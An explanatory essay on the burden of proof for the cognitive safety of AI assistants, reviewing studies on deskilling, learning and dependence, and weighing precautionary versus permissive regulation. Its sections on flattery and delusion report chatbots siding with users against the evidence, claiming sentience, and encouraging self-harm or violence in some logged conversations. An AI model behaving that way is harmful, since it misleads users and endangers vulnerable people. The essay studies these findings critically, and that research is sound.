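# Who bears the burden of proof for the cognitive safety of AI products

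## What would it mean to prove that an AI assistant is cognitively safe?

Everyday AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots and agents that companies sell to the public for ordinary tasks, such as drafting letters, explaining homework or planning a trip. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. CTV News reported that OpenAI passed one billion active users less than four years later, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Researchers have begun to ask how so much help affects the people who receive it. An assistant is cognitively safe if using it does not unacceptably damage people's skills, basic mental abilities, judgement, grip on reality or capacity to think for themselves. There is no agreement on who should have to show that an assistant is cognitively safe, when they should have to show it, or how convincing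 the evidence must be.

Suppose a woman who writes grant applications for a charity has used an AI assistant every working day for two years to plan and draft her documents and check her reasoning. Her applications have improved. Then her subscription lapses for a week, and she finds that she can't write a first page or hold an argument together as well as she once could. The assistant may have caused this, or she may be tired or remember her earlier ability too kindly. If she complains, must she show that the assistant weakened her abilities, or must the company show that it didn't? Who wins if neither has any evidence? And could a regulator have asked the company for evidence before she bought the product?

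### The parts of cognitive safety

Her trouble could have several causes, and a test for one may reveal nothing about the others. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review by four psychologists, separates skills from basic cognitive abilities. A skill is a learned behaviour, based on relevant knowledge, for doing a task well, such as arithmetic, flying an aeroplane or writing a grant application. A basic ability is a general mental capacity that many skills draw on, such as selective attention or working memory (holding a few things in mind while using them).

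People learn and maintain skills through practice. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool, and someone who offloads the practice itself will learn a skill badly or let it decay. Cash and colleagues regard the damage to learning as almost certain. But much depends on how people use the tool. A student who asks for a hint and then solves the problem still gets some practice, while submitting the machine's answer provides none.

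Cash and colleagues are more hopeful about basic abilities, which they call "stubbornly resistant" to substantial change. Their evidence comes mostly from attempts to improve these abilities. People who train on cognitive tasks get better at those tasks and at little else, and any wider change seems to come from using the same mental resources more efficiently. If deliberate exercise cannot enlarge working memory, a chatbot seems unlikely to shrink it. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because a capacity that exercise cannot raise might still decline with disuse, and training programmes are brief compared with a decade of daily offloading. Schooling, which lasts for years, is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and Cash and colleagues leave open whether long-term use of AI, or use in early childhood, might have a similar effect.

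The distinction matters when judging a company's evidence. The grant writer might do as well as ever on a test of working memory and still be unable to write. A company that tested only memory and attention, the abilities least likely to change, could truthfully report that it found no change.

Judgement is the capacity to weigh evidence and decide whether an answer, one's own or a machine's, is good enough. It fits neither category neatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, treats understanding, deliberation and self-regulation as necessary for people to form their own judgements and act on them. It describes research on whether AI use weakens critical thinking as being at an early stage. A person with sound judgement can still come to hold more false beliefs because an assistant supplies errors or agrees with the person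 against the evidence, which researchers call sycophancy. The accuracy of people's beliefs should therefore be measured separately.

Independence depends partly on whether a person habitually forms a view before consulting the assistant and can hold to it when the assistant disagrees. In *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, Dolan (2026) reports that Steven Shaw, who studies human reasoning, suggests people slip into "cognitive surrender" without realising it, adopting the machine's judgement as their own.

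Children raise a different difficulty, since they may have no established skill to lose. If an assistant writes a child's essays from the age of nine, the harm would be that she never learns to write them herself. Only comparing her with other children could reveal this, because she will improve on her earlier self every year anyway.

### The same phrase in medicine

Drug developers already speak of cognitive safety. Roiser, Nathan and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of cognitive safety in clinical drug development*, use the term for a treatment's effect on people's ability to take in, understand and store information, make decisions and respond appropriately. Older antihistamines, whose labels warn of sedation, dull thinking, and some heart, bladder and cancer drugs may too. The US Food and Drug Administration expects developers to assess cognition when a new drug has recognised effects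 on the nervous system, but according to Roiser and colleagues, many development programmes include no sensitive measure of it. Suárez Pinilla, Stoner and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Footprint of Medication Use*, conclude that the harm from common medicines across a population can be comparable to that from pollution. They recommend assessing cognition in every Phase 3 trial (the large trials late in a drug's development).

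A medicine acts on the brain while the patient takes it, so researchers test patients who are on the drug. An AI assistant may instead do harm because users stop practising skills, and their results can look normal or even improve while they are using it. Researchers therefore need to measure how well people perform after the AI is taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials that did this.

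### When losing a skill is a fair trade

The definition of cognitive safety contains the word "unacceptably" because people often give up skills to tools and seldom regret it. Plato condemned writing on much the same grounds as critics now condemn chatbots, but hardly anyone thinks literacy was a mistake. The calculator is the usual modern example. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. According to *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling, calculators do little or no cognitive harm to adults who already know how arithmetic works.

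Calculators are worth using for reasons that may not apply to AI assistants. A calculator is cheap, nearly always right and nearly always within reach. It takes over a narrow operation and leaves the user to decide which sum to do and whether the answer is plausible. The user also knows what they have given up. An assistant can fail on every one of these counts. Time (2026) contrasts AI with notebooks, calculators and maps, each of which relieves people of one mental process, whereas people can now hand over analysis, ideas and decisions as well. Evan Risko, one of the four psychologists behind the review, told the magazine that AI is starting to "creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that whether AI breaks with the calculator's record is an open empirical question.

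The worst skill to lose to an AI tool is surely the one needed to check it. A driver who cannot read a map still notices when the navigation system directs the car into a river, but someone who can no longer follow an argument has no comparable way of noticing a bad one. Giving up a skill for a tool's help is also a poor trade when the loss falls on someone else, such as a patient. Cash and colleagues discuss endoscopists who, after an AI detector was introduced, found growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without it.

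So the grant writer's lost fluency may not harm her if she chose to let it go, can count on having the assistant, and still knows a weak application when she sees one. The same loss is serious if she plans to apply for jobs that require a supervised writing test. Nobody can tell from a test score whether the loss harms her. Somebody has to decide how much loss is too much, for which people and in which skills, before anyone can prove that a product stays within the limit.

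### Four questions inside "the burden of proof"

For a product sold to the public, it is better to divide the burden of proof into parts, though people usually talk about it as a single thing that only one side has.

The burden of production is the duty to gather and present evidence. If it falls on the grant writer, she needs a record of how she wrote two years ago, which she does not have. If it falls on the company, the company must run studies. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker or lose. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In most American civil cases, a plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. These rules matter most when the evidence is thin. As *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains, if nobody introduces any evidence, whichever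 side has the burden loses.

Assigning the burden of proof also requires a default for what happens while the question is open. In a lawsuit over money, this default rarely needs stating because no money changes hands until the plaintiff wins. With a product, the default determines whether people can buy it in the meantime, and if a harm takes years to appear, the question will stay open for years.

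A law can set each of the four separately, so two people who both want to "shift the burden" to AI companies may want quite different laws. One law could oblige companies to run and publish studies but leave a regulator to persuade a court that the results show harm. Another could require the company to do the persuading but set an undemanding standard, or allow sales to adults but not to children in the meantime.

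Most regulatory regimes lean either permissive or precautionary. A permissive regime allows a product to be sold until someone else shows that it does harm. A precautionary regime bans or restricts the product until its maker shows that it is safe enough. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, describes the precautionary approach as a default "hold" on activities that may pose serious risks, which the proponent can lift by proving the risk acceptable. On Sachs's account, the dominant American rule is permissive, and a government agency must usually prove unacceptable risk before it restricts anything. Drug approval is an exception, but under the law at the time, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" to restrict an industrial chemical, and basic toxicity data did not exist for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware,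 toys and food packaging.

Sachs would apply this kind of precaution only to serious threats, and the hold can be as mild as a warning or a restriction on use. A weaker version, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, allows governments to act before the science is complete but does not shift the burden of proof.

Suppose a regulator decides that a year of using an assistant may lower adults' scores by at most 3 points out of 100 on a writing test taken without AI. A study compares users with non-users and estimates a range that very probably contains the true effect. Whichever side bears the burden of proof succeeds only if the whole range falls on its side of the 3-point limit, so the choice of who bears it decides the outcome when the range extends to both sides.

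| Effect on unassisted writing | Permissive regime: a critic must show a loss above 3 points | Precautionary regime: the maker must show a loss below 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, as nobody has done a study | On sale | Not on sale |
| Between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 2 | On sale | Not on sale |
| A loss of 1.5 to 2.5 points | On sale | On sale |
| A loss of 5 to 7 points | Withdrawn | Not on sale |

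The permissive and precautionary rules give opposite outcomes only when the evidence is inconclusive, and the outcome then depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Whoever bears it, the critic under the permissive rule or the maker under the precautionary one, also has a reason to pay for a better study.

A range from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 2 is consistent with a loss of twice the limit. Because the range includes zero, the company could still truthfully announce that the study found no statistically significant harm, but it would be a mistake to infer that the assistant is harmless. Roiser and colleagues warn drug researchers against this kind of inference, since a trial can fail to find a difference simply because it enrolled too few people.

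### Why the harm is hard to see

For AI assistants, the evidence may well stay unsettled for some time. Skills fade gradually over months, and few people took a test before they first used a chatbot. A weaker ability to build an argument is not a disease that doctors diagnose, so it will not appear in hospital records or in the side-effect reports that help regulators catch a bad drug. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) offers the public a free online self-check of how much thinking they hand to AI, which it describes as non-diagnostic. A high score describes a habit but does not show that the person's abilities have declined.

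Users' own impressions are a poor guide to whether an assistant is cognitively safe. A novice using an assistant can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the quality of the work no longer shows how competent the person is. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised scores on questions from the American law school admission test by about 3 points, while participants overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. These participants misjudged their assisted work, which does not prove that they would misjudge what they can do alone. Still, someone who feels cleverer than before has little reason to check. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who rely on external systems can mistake knowledge those systems supplied for their own. *The efficiency-gain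 illusion* (2026) reports that people also overestimate how much time and effort AI saves them on simple tasks, and that using it makes the error worse. Alam observes that when people hand over evaluation itself, the erosion of their judgement is the hardest kind for them to detect.

Widespread use makes even a rare harm matter, but it also makes the harm harder to study. If one in a hundred of OpenAI's weekly users lost a skill they needed, 12 million people would be affected, and each could easily blame age or tiredness. As assistants spread, people who do not use them become rarer and less typical, so researchers lose their comparison group. It is easier to survey heavy and light users at a single moment. Such surveys associate heavier use with lower scores for critical thinking, but they cannot distinguish an assistant that weakens its users' thinking from one that attracts people who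 already think less carefully. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) therefore concludes that they do not establish a decline in skill. To test for a decline, somebody has to assign the assistant to some people and not to others, then take it away and compare how the two groups manage without it.

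## What is known about how AI assistants affect their users' thinking?

Researchers have run several experiments of this kind, most of them short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three, each lasting about 15 minutes, with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. Some participants had an AI assistant for a series of problems, and then everyone attempted three more without one. In all three experiments, the assisted group solved fewer of those last problems than the group that had worked alone throughout. The size of the difference varied considerably, and the largest figure is the least trustworthy.

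### Fractions and reading, minutes later

In the first trial, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems that progressed from a single subtraction to three-step calculations. The assisted group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solution to each problem already loaded, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. On the last three problems, the assisted group solved 57% and the comparison group solved 74%. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was −0.45, which most psychologists would call a small to medium effect.

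Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But assisted participants who couldn't do fractions could satisfy this rule by copying the assistant's answers. The rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the assisted group. The comparison group therefore lost its weakest solvers while the assisted group kept most of its own, which would have produced a gap even if the assistant had no effect.

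The researchers recognised the problem and ran a second trial with 667 people. This time everyone attempted three easy fractions before the assistant appeared, and the researchers used those results to decide whom to exclude, which removed about 12% of each group. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions, so that both groups lost something from the screen before the final problems. The gap shrank, with the assistant group solving 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77% (d = −0.20, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03). That is roughly one extra unsolved problem for every six people tested. The interval narrowly excludes zero, and this estimate is better than the first trial's.

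In the third trial, participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed and chose how one author would answer the other. They did this five times, either with or without help, and then three times alone. Among the 168 people analysed, the assisted group got 76% of the final questions right and the comparison group 89% (d = −0.42, with an interval from −0.73 to −0.11). The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, but following an argument is closer to what people use assistants for than doing fractions is.

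The evidence that assistance makes people give up sooner is weaker. In the reading trial, the assisted group skipped 8% of the final questions and the comparison group skipped 1%. In the larger fractions trial, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). The first trial did show a significant difference, 20% against 11%, but it has the selection problem. Participants were also paid a flat fee and could skip any problem without penalty, so they had little reason to keep working on a fraction once the assistant was gone. They might persist longer with a task where the result matters to them, such as a tax return.

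Even a clean result from these trials would show only an immediate effect, because participants began the final problems right after losing access to the assistant. The researchers suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, which makes unaided work feel slow. An expectation formed in ten minutes might fade within hours. The comparison group had also just practised on 11 or 12 problems, so the assisted group may have missed some practice rather than lost any ability. People who used the assistant mainly to get answers did score 11 percentage points below their own pretest, while the comparison group stayed level, but that drop could also be temporary.

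In this research, it matters both how long people use an assistant and how long they then go without it before being tested. An effect is short-term if it appears when the assistant is taken away and wears off with rest or a little practice, and lasting if it remains days or months later, after people have had ordinary chances to recover. A study that tests people immediately after ten minutes of use cannot distinguish the two, or show whether daily use would make the effect grow, level off or disappear as people get used to switching between assisted and unassisted work.

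### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In the second fractions trial, 61% of the assisted group said afterwards that they had mainly wanted answers from the assistant. They solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost exactly the comparison group's score. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the assistant, solved 89%.

These results don't establish that hints are safe and answers harmful, because the participants chose for themselves how to use the tool. The people who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher than the comparison group, although both groups worked alone throughout. They can hardly have learned fractions from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, in ways that didn't show up on three easy pretest questions. The same may be true of the people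 who asked for hints.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this difficulty by randomising the price of help. They gave 124 graduates logic puzzles about putting six objects in the right order. For 20 minutes, some participants could pay a small amount from their bonus to have a simulated assistant reveal one object's position. Those offered cheap help asked for it about twice as often as those offered more expensive help, but use varied so much between people that this difference is uncertain. After the help ended, all the groups placed objects equally accurately, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had help and 87 for the group with more expensive help.

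Easy access to help slowed people down without making them less accurate, at least on puzzles they had first met that day. Wu and colleagues also found that the number of requests for help did not predict how much a person improved, after accounting for initial ability and independent effort. The share of time a person spent thinking before asking did predict improvement, but this is a correlation, and people who think longer before asking may be better learners.

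*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern among participants who played a board game scored in discs. AI help improved their play while they had it, but once it was gone, there was no reliable difference between them and players who had never had help. Only those who had explained their reasoning to the assistant on at least 40% of their turns did significantly better alone than the players without help, by about 1.8 discs a game. Again, explaining may not have caused the difference, since good players may simply talk more. People who did better with the assistant also tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31), which is a reason to distrust assisted scores as a sign of skill. The assisted group rated its success in the unassisted round more highly than the comparison group did, though its play was not reliably better.

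### Learning over days and weeks

Studies of students cover periods closer to the time it takes people to acquire skills. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Access raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it when both groups sat an exam without access.

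*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports that Bastani and colleagues also tried a version of the tool that supported students' own work, and that this partly reduced the harm. This is better evidence about the effects of how students use AI than anything in the fractions trials, because the researchers decided which students got which tool. It suggests that two products built on the same model can affect learning differently, so a finding about one shouldn't be applied to the other.

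*Faster Completion, Less Learning* adds observational evidence from millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The researchers estimated the effect of AI using differences in how easily problems could be handed to a chatbot and in whether students worked under supervision. They conclude that AI reduced both study time and the knowledge students built. The scale and ordinary setting are valuable, but the estimate depends on nothing else having changed for the easily delegated problems over the same period.

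Very few experiments have tested people long after they stopped using the assistant. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports one such experiment, in which 120 Brazilian business undergraduates had two weeks to prepare a presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT as they liked, and half were told to use only books, notes and ordinary web searches. Forty-five days later, 85 of them took a surprise test. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly and the other group 68.5%, a standardized difference (d) of −0.68, with a wide interval from −1.12 to −0.24.

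This is a large difference, and it lasted for six weeks. But it only concerns knowledge of a subject, and it does not show that the students became less able to study or reason. Barcaui did not test the students when they finished preparing, so nobody knows whether the ChatGPT group forgot more or had learned less in the first place. The test covered the whole set of topics, although each student had prepared only one. Nearly three in ten students never took it, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided chatbots.

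The ChatGPT group had also studied for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65 but remained statistically significant. A company might argue that learning somewhat less in little more than half the time is a reasonable tradeoff, while a teacher would probably prefer that students spend the extra time studying.

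Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, 35 minutes in computer rooms to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. In half the rooms, students could use ordinary ChatGPT, with no special instructions or safeguards. Everyone then took a test without it. Students who had been given access to ChatGPT scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, or about 6 percentage points. A week later, again without AI, they were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations.

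These results probably differ partly because the students used their time differently. In the American experiment, AI did not shorten the session, but students spent about 10% less time drafting and more time reading and looking things up. They mostly asked for explanations of difficult concepts, and only 16% used AI to draft their answers. They could also win money for correct answers. Contractor and Reyes warn that AI could still harm learning overall if students elsewhere use it mainly to save effort. In their experiment, students with AI access also broke the rules of the test more often, which may have raised their scores.

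Brain recordings have added little to these results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 adults wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. The more outside help people had, the less connected their brain activity was while they wrote. In the first session, 83% of the language-model users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. Critics have published objections to the analysis, and only 18 people returned for a session in which they switched conditions. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cautions that the findings concern engagement during the task and do not establish permanent change in the brain. People would be expected to engage less when a model does part of the writing.

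### People who already have the skill

Unlike students, who are still acquiring skills, the grant writer already had hers. The closest evidence on people like her concerns doctors using a specialised detector rather than a chatbot. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies the doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

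*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured. If the fall reflects lost skill, the doctors missed growths in some patients that they would have found a few months earlier.

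The study is hard to interpret because nobody assigned the software at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* collects the published criticisms. The patients seen before and after the software was introduced differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But a study with 19 doctors could easily miss a fall in rarer findings, which weakens this last objection. The differences between the patients are a more serious problem, which only a comparison with doctors who never had the software could address.

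Aviation provides an older parallel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research by Casner and colleagues on pilots who fly highly automated aircraft. The pilots' manual control stayed largely intact, but they got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If AI assistants have similar effects, a grant writer might type as fluently as ever but find it harder to see what an application needs. This is only an analogy, and nobody appears to have tested it on people who write for a living.

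### Flattery and judgement

The best evidence on sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond when people describe their own conduct. Across 11 leading models, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the storyteller in 51% of 2,000 stories from an online forum whose members had agreed that the storyteller was in the wrong.

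The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was randomly set either to validate their behaviour or to disapprove of it. Afterwards, people who had talked to the validating version were more convinced they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply.

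Participants rated the replies of the version that misled them as better, trusted it more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but Cheng and colleagues found no sign that this reduced the reply's influence. Customers' enjoyment and repeated use of a product are therefore poor evidence that it is good for their judgement.

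The experiments don't show how much of the effect comes from flattery. They compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the other side, and included no neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot persuading people away from their original view. The researchers also measured opinions and intentions immediately after a single conversation. Someone who is wrongly confident at that point may still apologise the next day, and no one has shown that months of agreement weaken the ability to see another point of view.

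### Dependence and delusion

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. Dependence bears on whether somebody can hold a view without the chatbot's support, though none of these outcomes is a measure of thinking.

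*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that people who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month-long study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk; some averaged one minute a day and one averaged nearly 28. People may turn to a chatbot more when their month is going badly, so the correlation does not show that longer use caused these outcomes. The questions the researchers registered in advance were about the type of voice and the type of conversation.

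The researchers did randomly assign whether people spoke or typed to the chatbot and what kind of conversation they had. With time of use held constant, people who spoke were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Those told to discuss personal matters were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked. However, voice users talked for longer than text users, and holding time of use constant can distort the results when the assignment itself changed it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell a little during the trial, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain this.

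The most extreme cases are people who lose touch with reality. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users who said, or whose families said, that the experience had harmed them psychologically. About half the logs contained invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. In 21% of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. More than 70% of chatbot messages showed some sign of sycophancy, by the lower of the paper's two figures, but this broad category includes summarising the user's point back to them.

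Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in just over half of these cases, and encouraged self-harm or made it easier in about 10%. When users wrote of violence towards others, the chatbots encouraged them in either 17% or 33% of cases (the paper gives both figures). These percentages are approximate because a second AI model labelled most of the messages, and it agreed with the researchers' labels about 78% of the time.

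These logs prove that such conversations happen and show in detail how a chatbot can feed a delusion. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Moore and colleagues sought out people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. They also had no matching logs from heavy users who stayed well. Nor is it possible to determine from the logs whether a particular user would have become deluded anyway. For example, messages expressing romantic interest tended to come before much longer conversations, but attachment may be either a cause or a result of talking longer. There is also evidence that chatbots benefit some vulnerable people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list.

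### The record of older technologies

Anyone who predicts that AI assistants will cause general mental decline has to account for the many similar predictions that failed, including those about writing and calculators. The most quoted evidence that the internet weakens memory is a 2011 study by Sparrow and colleagues, which reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that parts of that result have repeatedly failed to replicate.

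The largest reassuring study, by Benge and Scullin, pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that devices in general cause cognitive decline, but it is less helpful about AI assistants. People in the early stages of decline often stop using devices that confuse them, which would make technology look protective even if it had no effect. Learning to manage email or a new phone at 75 also exercises the mind in a way that asking a chatbot to write the email does not.

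The evidence on navigation is less reassuring than the calculator studies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites work by Dahmani and Bohbot in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. This is also an association, but the work followed people over time and concerns an ability that the tool replaces. Together with the calculator studies, it suggests asking which part of a task a tool takes over and whether people still practise that part elsewhere. Pupils who used calculators still had mathematics lessons, whereas hardly anyone takes lessons in navigation.

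The strongest evidence on AI assistants comes from studies of a few minutes or weeks of use by students and adults recruited online. In the table below, a finding counts as "shown" if at least one randomised experiment supports it for the people and task tested, and as "suggested" if it rests on correlations, uncontrolled comparisons or case records.

| | Shown | Suggested | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
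| **Minutes of use** | Adults can do slightly worse alone straight afterwards on fractions and reading | They may also give up sooner | Whether the effect survives a night's sleep |
| **Days or weeks** | Students can learn less or more, depending on the tool and setting; differences in knowledge can last a week to six weeks | Heavier chatbot use goes with loneliness and dependence | Whether people lose general reasoning ability |
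| **Months or years** | No randomised evidence | Endoscopists may detect less without AI after a few months | Whether losses accumulate, level off or reverse |
| **Children and teenagers** | Unrestricted help in mathematics practice can lower exam scores | AI may reduce study time on problems that are easy to delegate | What happens to children who never learn a skill unaided |
| **Working-age adults** | Short-term effects on simple tasks and on opinions about personal disputes | Experienced professionals may lose some skill | Effects on writing, planning and other skills used daily at work |
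| **Older adults** | No randomised evidence on AI assistants | General technology use goes with less cognitive impairment | Whether AI assistants protect, harm or do neither |
| **Asking for answers** | Tools that readily give answers can impair learning | People who mainly ask for answers do worst alone | How much copying a skilled person can do without losing the skill |
| **Asking for hints or explanations** | A tool that supports students' own work can reduce the harm to learning | People who reason for themselves before or while using AI do better alone | Whether people keep using it this way when answers are available |
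| **Seeking advice or company** | One agreeable conversation leaves people surer they are right than one critical conversation | Chatbots can reinforce delusions in some users | How common serious harm is, and who is at risk |

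## When harm is uncertain, what decides who should have to prove what?

Some of those unknowns may last for years while people go on using AI assistants. Waiting for better evidence still means deciding whether to leave a product on sale or withhold it in the meantime. Governments have faced the same choice over chemicals, crops and drugs. Much of the argument has been about the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious harm before science has confirmed it. Critics often attack a different version of the principle from the one its defenders support.

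### Weak and strong precaution

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. When the environment is threatened with serious or irreversible damage, governments may not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But a government could still comply while doing nothing, as long as it gave a different reason.

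The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) says more specifically that precautions should be proportionate and consistent with how similar products are treated. Officials should compare the consequences of acting and not acting, and review the measures as evidence arrives. Funding research or warning the public can count as a precaution. The Commission also asks officials to consider harms that appear ten or twenty years later, because they can reduce such harms only while people are still being exposed.

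European law presumes that medicines, pesticides and food additives are dangerous until their makers show otherwise. For most other products, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger, according to *The precautionary principle*, an official EUR-Lex summary. The Commission would let legislators shift that burden to makers case by case, but not as a general rule. Its guidance concerns the environment and the health of people, animals and plants, and it isn't obvious that a cognitive loss, such as losing the ability to write a grant application, counts as harm to health.

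The best-known strong version came from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records that they called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Their statement neither requires the threat to be serious nor sets a standard of proof, and these two omissions have caused much of the later trouble.

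There are positions in between. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a list of four from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Applied to an assistant that may weaken pupils' mathematics, they would work roughly as follows:

- Regulators may act although the evidence is uncertain.
- They must keep use well below the level at which studies have found harm.
- They must require the best available design, perhaps a tutor that makes pupils do their own work, unless the company shows that there is no appreciable risk.
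- They must ban the assistant until the company shows this.

Only the last two shift the burden of proof, and only the last takes the product off the market. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts do not think the precautionary principle itself calls for bans or a reversed burden. Someone can therefore support precaution for AI assistants without taking a position on who should have to prove what.

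### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts weak precaution, which he calls a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand certainty before they accept any regulation. He objects that strong precaution gives no guidance. A rule that forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm also forbids regulation, because regulation carries risks too. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water can make the water so expensive that people dig private wells, which may contain more arsenic. Slow drug approval can keep patients from getting good drugs as well as bad ones.

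A regulator who withholds an AI assistant to protect its users' writing skills also withholds it from a dyslexic man who needs help with a letter to his landlord. If both losses count as threats, the regulator can't use a rule against threats to choose between them.

Sunstein thinks people find strong precaution workable because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and dramatic cases come to mind most easily. This may well describe public reaction to reports of chatbots feeding delusions. But people could overlook slow damage to skills, because users like the grant writer notice the help every morning and have no occasion to notice the decline.

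Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks an unusually extreme version of the precautionary principle, one that demands regulation of any possible risk, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. Sachs's own version covers only serious threats and lets the company lift the restriction, so it does not forbid everything. American law already works this way for pesticides, large sources of air pollution and hazardous waste sites, and it has not eliminated any of them. The standard can even be that benefits exceed harms, which still requires weighing the risks on both sides but makes the company do it.

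Alan Randall and Daniel Steel have added to this reply. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, Randall points out that Sunstein's argument assumes acting and not acting are about equally risky, which was false in past cases such as asbestos. Steel proposes a consistency test, under which a version of the principle is acceptable only if it does not also condemn the precaution it recommends. If very weak evidence would justify both withholding an assistant and forbidding anyone to withhold it, legislators should raise the standard of evidence until only one of the two is justified.

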